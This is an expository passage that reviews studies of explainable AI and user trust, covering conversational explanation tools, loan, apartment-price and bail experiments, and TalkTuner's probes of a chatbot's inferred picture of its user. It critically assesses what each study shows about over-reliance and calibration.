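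Suppose someone asks a model that predicts diabetes what would happen to its predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index were 10 points higher. TalkToModel works as follows:

1. A language model translates the question into operations: select patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, and predict.
2. The system carries out these operations on the data and the diabetes model.
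3. It puts the results into a prepared sentence. In the paper's example, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

If the user then asks about "these people", the system applies the same selection again. The language model can choose only valid operations and doesn't write the answer, so it can't invent a result, but it can misread the question. The best version translated 64% to 77% of test questions into exactly the right operations, depending on the dataset. When a question needed a combination of operations that wasn't in the training examples, the share fell to between 24% and 51%. Each answer includes a description of the patients and the change it covers, so a careful reader can notice a misreading. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

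TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. It runs LIME with four kernel widths, as well as SHAP, then slightly changes the features that each method ranks highest. It keeps the explanation whose top features move the prediction most. The user doesn't have to pick a method, but she won't know if the other methods produced different explanations.

Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard that could do similar analyses. They recruited 45 health workers, almost none of whom had training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning practitioners. Everyone used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

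| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Practitioners, dashboard | Practitioners, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

People took a median of 76 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, but only 54% of practitioners agreed, even though they had correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One practitioner said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

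Much of TalkToModel's advantage came from making information easier to find. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for one patient, which required opening the right tab, selecting the patient and ranking the features. The study shows that people can get answers more easily by typing questions than by using the dashboard. But the researchers supplied the questions, so the study doesn't show that people would think of useful ones themselves, and it doesn't show that they would use the answers to decide when to trust the model.

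### When explanations accompany a decision

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether tools like these improve people's decisions. At Delft University of Technology, they had 306 people judge ten loan applications. Participants first decided whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

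The control group saw only the advice. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a what-if editor and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A third group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. The fourth group's chatbot also steered participants towards the three features they had said mattered most to their own decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants with explanations had to look at two kinds of explanation for every loan.

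The table shows what people did when they and the AI initially disagreed, along with their final accuracy and average time.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Steering chatbot | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
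| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

All four tools made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. The GPT-4 chatbot had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's, and its users also had the poorest grasp of which features most influenced the AI. Only the scripted chatbot made people significantly more likely than the control group to accept correct advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

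The tests found no significant difference between conversation and the dashboard in understanding or trust, although the paper's abstract says that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust. Participants with the dashboard or either scripted chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but their ratings of its reliability did not differ significantly.

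He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they felt they understood the AI better than they did. A fluent chatbot might strengthen that feeling. The study didn't test this directly, and tiredness is another possible cause, since the GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the control group. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their registered plan. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten loans, so each person's score for resisting wrong advice is based on at most three loans.

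*Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023) reports the same over-reliance among 245 people. That is also the number of people in the four groups without GPT-4, so the paper seems to be an earlier account of the same experiment, not a replication.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that people need exploration tools to assess a model. But participants explored each loan only after seeing the AI's advice, when it was natural to look for reasons to accept it. The mail sorter's user explored before she had to rely on the sorter for tradespeople's invoices, and she predicted each result. Exploring in advance may work better, but the Delft experiment didn't test this.

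### Higher ratings from interactive explanations

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found that interactive explanations raised trust. Fifteen people judged loan applications with advice from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Each person received one of three kinds of explanation or none. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one.

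With about four people per group, the averages are very uncertain, although the paper reports a statistically significant difference. More importantly, it doesn't give separate averages for the good and bad systems. Suppose people without explanations rated their trust in the good system at 3.5 and the bad one at 2.5, while people with interactive explanations rated them at 4.5 and 3.9. Average trust would rise from 3.0 to 4.2, but the gap between the systems would shrink from 1.0 to 0.6, so people would be worse at distinguishing them. Sunny observed that participants accepted the bad system more readily when they could question it.

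Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust accounted for about 18% when all participants were pooled, though the paper also lists negative correlations within individual groups. Sunny's software recorded every decision, so comparing how often each group accepted wrong advice would have been more informative than the ratings.

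### Questions that users don't think to ask

People tend to ask about what they already suspect. A mail sorter's user might try changing the sender or deleting "urgent", but she has no reason to ask about the arrival time unless she suspects it matters. The MIT students had theories about race, gender and age, and noticed the officer only when they saw the nearest counterfactual. The steering chatbot at Delft, by contrast, directed people to features they had already named, so it was unlikely to surprise them, and it didn't significantly improve on the ordinary scripted chatbot.

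Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of features. If the user had deleted only "invoice" from the message she started with, its score would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, and she would have concluded that the word always helps. She discovered the problem because she had already changed the sender. With 30 features that can each be present or absent, there are 30 possible single changes to a message but 435 possible pairs, far more than anyone would try by hand.

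A tool can help by suggesting cases. LIME's submodular pick chooses messages that show varied reasons, and BETA can write rules for whichever kind of mail the user asks about. TalkToModel can describe where a model often goes wrong, such as a group of 53 patients in the paper's example for whom 62.3% of the predictions were wrong. Finding such groups would be very useful for a personal model, but it requires cases with known correct answers. Barbu and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. These are convenient but may keep the user on the subject she started with. In their study, five people with healthcare backgrounds tried both this assistant and a dashboard with the same explanations. The assistant was easier to start using, while the dashboard let them see the model's general behaviour alongside a single case. All three people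 interviewed wanted a combination of the two.

Software can also help users check more of a model's work. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes* describes a system for testing an email assistant methodically, which helped people find mistakes significantly more effectively than unguided testing. In ten minutes, users assessed the assistant's work on an average of 117 messages. With a larger collection, the same ten minutes of effort was enough to assess 623 of 1,448 messages. This makes testing much more practical, but if a tool applies a person's judgments to messages she hasn't read, it can also repeat her mistakes there.

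A tool could automatically try many hypothetical changes to a case. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) proposes that practitioners specify how a model's inputs might change and then test how its predictions respond. For example, the user of a mail sorter could say that the time of day and the length of a greeting shouldn't matter. The tool would then vary both at random and report how often the label changed. If 59 random variations all gave the same label, the user could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such variations would change it. But this estimate depends on choosing realistic variations, so the paper recommends repeating the tests under different plausible assumptions.

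For an adaptive model, the most useful cases to examine may be those where an update changed the output. The What-If Tool can run two models on the same data and show where they disagree. In the earlier mail sorter example, the update corrected 15 of 100 rankings and introduced errors in ten others. If the sorter kept its previous version, it could show the user just those 25 messages, and she would see all ten new errors without reading the other 75. It could also run both versions on invented messages, such as a plumber's first invoice, to reveal changes that her existing mail would not show.

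## Experiments in which explanations raised trust without good reason

Larger experiments with simpler explanations than those in the Delft loan experiment have also found that seeing reasons can make people worse at rejecting bad advice. The over-reliance at Delft may therefore not have been due only to the small number of loans and the slow tools.

### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features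 for some people and eight for others. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and all versions of the model predicted the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

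People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions than everyone else (p < 0.001), so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden (p = 0.5). Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model. People who saw the two-feature model's workings also rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. There was no significant difference in confidence when the experiment was repeated with prices cut to a tenth.

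The model badly overpriced the last two apartments. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, a premium few buyers would pay. People who could see the $350,000 figure could have noticed the problem, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see it (p = 0.003). For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model estimated the price best, people who saw only the model's prediction did worse, and people who also saw its workings did worst.

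The researchers then changed the conditions to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of showing the workings on how well people corrected large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before learning about the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | Worse |
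| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a message drawing attention to the rooms removed the harm, which fits this view. But the message also included a request to take the unusual rooms into account. That is close to telling people not to accept the model's price, so the message might have helped whatever the cause of the problem.

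More detail also seemed to make ordinary apartments harder to judge. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions and made the least accurate estimates of any group with a model. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in both of the first two experiments.

In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber had 80 people predict students' final grades, receive advice from a model, and revise their predictions if they wished. Here too, people advised by a readable model took no more account of the advice than those advised by an opaque one, with or without LIME's explanations. However, the readable model was off by 4.64 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 20, and the opaque one by 2.90, so participants may have understood the readable model and sensibly given it less weight.

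### Whether explanations make a team more accurate

Some earlier studies had found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong. In one of those earlier studies, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with an AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

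Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's developer Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some of the 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone except a control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

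People judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. On this task and two others, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations never significantly improved on showing confidence. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a researcher did no better than those generated by LIME.

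These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on the 42 would cancel a loss of about five points on the eight.

With book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned early to be wary of the AI.

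The AI's confidence was hard to improve on because it already indicated where most of the mistakes were. In each of the two review tasks, someone who checked only the 25 reviews the AI was least confident about could have caught seven of its eight mistakes. But the researchers had first used a separate set of labelled reviews to adjust the confidence scores to match the AI's real accuracy. A personal model in its first weeks has few corrections to calibrate with, so its confidence would probably be a poorer guide.

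Participants tended to like the explanations anyway. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations written by a researcher rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Researchers relying on these ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked.

### Rules that match a model but give other reasons

People who saw the apartment model's workings saw the real reasons for its predictions. An explanation of an opaque model can be worse, because it can give the wrong reasons even when it matches nearly all the model's predictions.

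Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how much an explanation can affect trust in a model. They asked 41 law students familiar with bail decisions to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released. The model used race and gender, the two features the students most wanted such a model to leave out. Each student saw either the model's own rules or one of three other sets of rules describing it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. All three descriptions agreed with the model's predictions in at least 97% of cases.

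Only 9% of students who saw the model's own rules trusted it. Of the three descriptions, one mentioned race and gender, and 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. Trust was 70% and 88% among students who saw the other two. Each group had only about ten people, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. The students' written reasons also depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

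Different rules can match the same predictions because features often occur together, like the school's address and the word "pupils" in the earlier example. A mail sorter might put everything from that address first and ignore the word. If the word almost never occurs in other mail, the rule "messages that mention pupils come first" will still agree with the sorter almost perfectly. If the school changes its address, the sorter will stop putting the school's messages first, and a user who believed the rule will not know why. Measuring fidelity on her old mail would not have revealed the error, because the real rule and the false one almost always gave the same result.

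She could discover the difference with an exploration tool by changing the address on one message and leaving the text alone. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six more participants, who could explore the bail model by asking for rules organised around features of their choice. Only one of the six trusted it. This is some evidence that people need exploration tools to assess a model, but six people is very few, and these six already knew to ask about race and gender. A mail sorter's user might not think to test the school's address.

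### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such arguments affect people who cannot easily check them. They showed high school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems came with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

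The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| DeepSeek R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
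| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports a weaker conclusion. People who saw an argument for the answer accepted wrong answers about four points more often than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted right answers fourteen points more often. The full reasoning also raised acceptance of right answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. It helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did.

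The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. According to its introduction, reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in its results, false trust was 47% without an explanation and between 41% and 44% in the other four conditions. Each acceptance rate in the table comes from about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points between conditions could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers.

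The experiment gives better evidence that feeling helped by an explanation doesn't mean judging well. When people said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. They gave these ratings after judging each answer, so accepting an answer may also have made its reasoning seem more helpful.

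### Personality

If some people are easier to persuade than others, an assistant could adjust its explanations to its user. Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, looked for such differences among 149 people. Participants completed a 44-item personality inventory and a test of AI knowledge. They then predicted from census records whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts of the features behind them. The model was right about four of the eight.

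The researchers found no significant effect of personality with linear models, in which an effect can only rise or fall steadily. They then tried models that allow more complicated patterns, and in these conscientiousness predicted changes in people's confidence, which rose sharply with conscientiousness, dipped, and then rose slightly. A combination of neuroticism and experience with machine learning predicted changes in trust. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They tested twelve characteristics and combinations of them against five outcomes, so a few effects would probably appear by chance.

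In another exploratory result, people who knew more about AI were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong or to ignore it when it was right (p < 0.05). This seems more useful to designers than the personality results, because an assistant can teach users about AI but can't change a user's personality.

Participants' trust rose by an average of 3 points, out of a possible 72, after they used the model. Even this small rise was unwarranted, because the model answered a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Everyone who saw the model's predictions also saw the charts, so the study cannot show whether the charts caused the rise.

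### Explanations that are quick to check

An explanation can protect people from bad advice if checking it takes less work than doing the task themselves. Suppose an assistant tells its user that a report is due on Friday. If it also shows her the sentence in her manager's email that sets the deadline, she can check the date in seconds, whereas finding the email herself might take minutes. An argument that one message matters more than another is less useful if she has to read both messages to judge it.

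In the house search described earlier, where checking was easy, people submitted 15% of the wrong suggestions they looked at. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, most people could not check the answers, and they accepted 47% to 58% of the wrong ones. The experiments differed in many other ways, and the house recommender gave no reasons, so the comparison is better evidence that easy checking helps than that explanations do.

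Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also reported checking the AI's reasons more often when checking took less effort. In the two review tasks, 17% of those who mentioned using the explanations used them to check the AI's reasoning, which meant comparing a few highlighted words with the surrounding text. Only 2% did so on the LSAT, where they had to follow a logical argument.

Highlights were as easy to check in beer reviews as in book reviews, but they still made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes about beer. Among people who mentioned using the explanations for beer reviews, 27% said the highlights helped them read faster. Someone who skims from one highlighted compliment to the next can easily miss a complaint at the end of the review.

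### Answering before seeing the advice

Bansal and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues both suggest asking people for their own answer before they see the model's. The third apartment experiment offers some support. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, and were reminded of their estimates when they revised them. Those who then saw the model's workings corrected its two large errors about as well as those who didn't, with no detectable difference (p = 0.34 for the apartment with two bathrooms and 0.85 for the one with three).

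Other features of the experiment could explain this. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict, and a good guess may have fixed a high price in their minds. The third and fourth experiments both left out this step, but in the fourth, showing people the model's workings did harm again unless they saw the warning. The improvement in the third is therefore more likely due to participants' early estimates. A firmer test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the model's prediction.

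Having people answer before they see an AI's advice does not always prevent unwarranted trust. Participants in the Delft experiment judged each loan first, and explanations still made them more likely to give up a correct answer.

People's first answers can also become less independent of a model as they get used to it. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, participants took each apartment in turn, giving an estimate, seeing the model's prediction and then revising their estimate. Those who could see how the two-feature model worked soon gave first estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did (p < 0.001). They had probably learned how much it added for a bathroom or a square foot. Someone who has used a mail sorter for months may likewise have picked up its criteria for urgent mail.

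For everyday mail, answering first would defeat the purpose of a sorter. It would be more practical as an occasional test, in which the user ranks ten new messages and then compares her order with the sorter's.

### Arguments for and against

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only an argument in favour of an answer accepted 58% of wrong answers, while people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 47%. But those who saw both sides also accepted fewer right answers, 68% compared with 74%. Showing both sides therefore helps overall when half the answers are wrong, but it helps less when an AI is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers for people to reject and more right ones they might doubt.

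We can estimate when the exchange stops being worthwhile by assuming that these acceptance rates stay the same. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, switching from one-sided to two-sided arguments changes the share of answers that people judge correctly by

0.111 × (1 − a) − 0.063 × a

Two-sided arguments therefore lead to more correct judgements than one-sided ones only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would judge 68% of its answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 65% with two-sided ones. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as refusing a right one, two-sided arguments remain better until the AI is right about 88% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers from an AI that they knew was usually right.

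Bansal and colleagues tried a method that could avoid much of this loss. It explained only the AI's top answer when the AI was confident, and its top two when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, as intended, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence (p = 0.31 for beer, 0.28 for books and 0.87 for the LSAT). Someone who rejects the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has to choose among the other three.

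### What applies to a personal model

The user of a personal model often knows the right answer, because the model's task is to predict what she wants. Palod and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge helps people judge answers much more accurately. Participants who saw an answer without an explanation judged it correctly 80% of the time if they said they already knew how to solve the problem, but only 47% of the time if they said they couldn't solve it. None of the explanations raised accuracy above 80% for people who knew the answer, though some of these percentages may rest on only a dozen or so judgments. A persuasive argument is therefore less likely to mislead the user when she judges the ranking of a message she has read than when the assistant tells her that she will finish a report on time, or that a message she hasn't opened can wait.

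But the apartment results suggest that a model may mislead even someone who could judge well without it. People without a model made better estimates for the two-bathroom apartment than people who had seen the model's price. A mail sorter's user might decide that a message is unimportant partly because she found it at the bottom of the inbox. Her mistake would be harder to detect than one about an apartment, because there is nothing like a sale price to check her judgment against.

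Lakkaraju and Bastani's result applies almost unchanged to a model that ranks a user's messages. The law students had firm views about which reasons a bail model should use, just as a user has views about why a message should come first. Knowing which reasons were good did not help the students judge the model when the rules they saw left out the reasons it actually used.

Average accuracy is a less suitable measure for a personal model than for judging beer reviews, because some of the personal model's mistakes do much more harm than others. If an explanation makes a user slightly better at accepting correct rankings but much worse at spotting messages wrongly ranked low, her accuracy might stay the same, but she could miss a message from her son's school. Bansal and colleagues' participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could notice when they were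 trusting the AI too much. A user gets no such feedback about messages she never opens.

The warning about unusual apartments could work well in a personal assistant. When an invoice arrives from a stranger, a mail sorter could display a warning that it has learned from very few like it and that the user should check its ranking. The apartment researchers chose the unusual cases themselves, but a sorter would need a reliable way to detect them. It would also have to show the warning sparingly. In the first week of a new job, most of the user's mail would be unusual, and a warning on every message would not help her choose which ones to check.

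## Showing a chatbot's picture of its user

An explanation of one output doesn't show what the model has inferred about its user in general, which may affect every later output. A chatbot can treat someone as poor or badly educated without ever mentioning it. Designers have tried two ways of showing users the chatbot's picture of them. One is to read it from the activity inside the neural network, and the other is to have the system keep it in ordinary sentences that the user can edit.

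### How TalkTuner reads a user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows how the chatbot appears to represent its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner uses LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023.

This network represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from these activations. Like Gmail's mail sorter, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each category, such as "older adult" against every other age group. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is"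 after the user's last message and took the activations at the last word of that sentence.

The researchers had no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary people. The models were prompted, for example, to make a conversation reflect the user's gender. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text, and its guesses matched the intended labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't judge education reliably. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations kept out of training.

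These scores don't by themselves show that the network has a user model. Conversations written to reflect someone's gender are full of clues, so a classifier that only counted words might also do well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input:

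share of the headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe identifies gender 94% of the time and the ceiling is 96%. If counting words gives 60%, the probe recovers 34 of the 36 points between that baseline and the ceiling. If counting words gives 92%, the probe recovers only two of the four points, and its high score mostly reflects the wording. Garg re-examined four well-known claims from probing studies, including that language models represent their users' demographics. The text itself largely explained some of them, while others held up.

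Chen and colleagues' probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which they take as evidence that the probes weren't just picking up the words. But deeper layers might make the clues easier to separate without the chatbot using that information. A better test of whether it does is to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

### How control probes change the answers

To change what the network assumes, TalkTuner adds a vector to its activations:

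new activations = old activations + N × v

Here *v* is the list of weights from a probe, so adding it moves the activations in the probe's direction for, say, older adults. *N* sets the size of the shift. Chen and colleagues set *N* to 8, applied the shift in ten of the network's layers, and repeated it until the answer was complete.

They trained a second set of probes for this purpose, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the unfinished sentence. The control probes read attributes slightly less accurately than the reading probes but were better at changing answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes learned from activations the network produces while preparing to do many different tasks, not only while guessing an attribute.

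For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, with its activations shifted in opposite directions. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which kind of user, a task where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Attribute | Users compared | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
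|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult and adolescent | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | Female and male | 93% | 80% |
| Education | College and some schooling | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | High and low | 97% | 93% |

This is good evidence that the probes found something that can affect answers, but weaker evidence about how much the chatbot's assumptions matter in an ordinary conversation. The researchers chose questions where the attribute might matter and compared users at opposite extremes, and a strength of 8 may push the activations further than a real conversation would. Some changes were serious, though. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

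### The dashboard and its accuracy

TalkTuner's panel sits beside the conversation and starts with all four attributes "unknown". As the user chats, the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a percentage for confidence. She can click an arrow to fix an attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then answers again. The arrows change the network's estimate of the user and leave the conversation as it was, whereas a what-if editor changes the input.

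Nineteen people tried it while thinking aloud. They asked for advice about a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, one with the panel for another, and one with the panel and its controls for the third. Sixteen were students or researchers, all had degrees, and nine had doctorates.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's readings of age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time on average. The researchers hadn't asked about socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check it. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The gap is uncertain because there were only eight men and eleven women, but women also sometimes expressed frustration in the interviews at the chatbot's picture of them.

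The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so alike. Of the 19, at least 17 were in the panel's "adult" category, which runs from 18 to 64, all were in its highest education category, and 11 were women. A panel that displayed "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. TalkTuner's guesses still merit some credit because they were made without advance information about who would take part, but the study can't show how well it would distinguish a teenager from a pensioner.

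The panel can be wrong about the user and still correctly show how the chatbot is treating them. One man, for example, saw that the panel had him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. Someone judging the chatbot needs this kind of accuracy most, but they measured only whether the panel matched the person. To measure how well it matched the chatbot's behavior, they could have asked judges to guess from the answers alone what sort of user the chatbot was treating the person as, then compared those guesses with the panel.

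### What the panel did to trust

Participants wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0). They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. Ten linked their trust to the panel's accuracy. One said they trusted the chatbot more when the panel was correct, because it had "a correct opinion on me and what I'm looking for".

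When advice depends on who is asking, such as what to wear, it is reasonable to trust a chatbot more if its picture of the user is accurate. But that accuracy is a poor guide to whether the chatbot has its facts right. For example, a chatbot can correctly infer that its user is a young woman with a doctorate and still recommend a hotel that doesn't exist.

The controls often lowered trust. Nearly half the participants found biased answers, many by changing the settings. One who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got only eight days after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Three people received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A woman who got better answers that way said it felt as if "there was an extra filter over it". But the man who was offered dresses would have welcomed conventional suggestions for men, so Chen and colleagues suggest that some users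 need control over a chatbot's stereotypes more than they need a chatbot without them.

As with the husky classifier, a loss of trust is a good result if the fault is real. The experiment with 30 questions makes it plausible that many of these faults were real. But a participant comparing two answers can't be sure that the setting caused the difference, because chatbots can give longer or shorter answers for many reasons. Asking the same question several times under each setting would help. The study also didn't record whether people became better at rejecting bad advice, or include a misleading panel for comparison. The students who believed AutoCoder's invented reasons might well have believed invented demographics too. Giving some participants a panel with random readings would show whether people can tell when the panel is wrong about the chatbot.

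### Probing newer models

Later work extends TalkTuner's technique but not its study of trust. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used the same unfinished sentence to train probes on several language models. Its simulated users introduced themselves with or without stating their demographic group, and the probes had an extra category for introductions that gave no information. In every model, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers.

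Such scores may not carry over to real conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes in a similar way, by putting an explicit cue about the user before an ordinary request. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on more examples of this kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations. The score fell as steeply on Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. TalkTuner's probes learned from whole conversations, which are closer to real use, but they were also less accurate with real users than with imaginary ones.

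Holmov and colleagues offer a method that learns from natural conversations and needs no labels:

1. Show the network a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, recording the probability it gives each answer.
2. Compress the network's activations from the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. Add these numbers, through a second learned step, to the activations of a copy of the network that sees the questions but not the conversation.
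4. Adjust both steps until the copy gives the same answers.

The copy gets information about the user only through the 128 numbers, so they have to contain the answers the network would give about her. Probes trained on these numbers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on natural conversations. The probes aim to predict the network's judgment of the user, whether or not it is true, which is the right target for a panel meant to show how a chatbot is treating someone. But the method assumes that the network's answers about the user reflect the assumptions it acts on.

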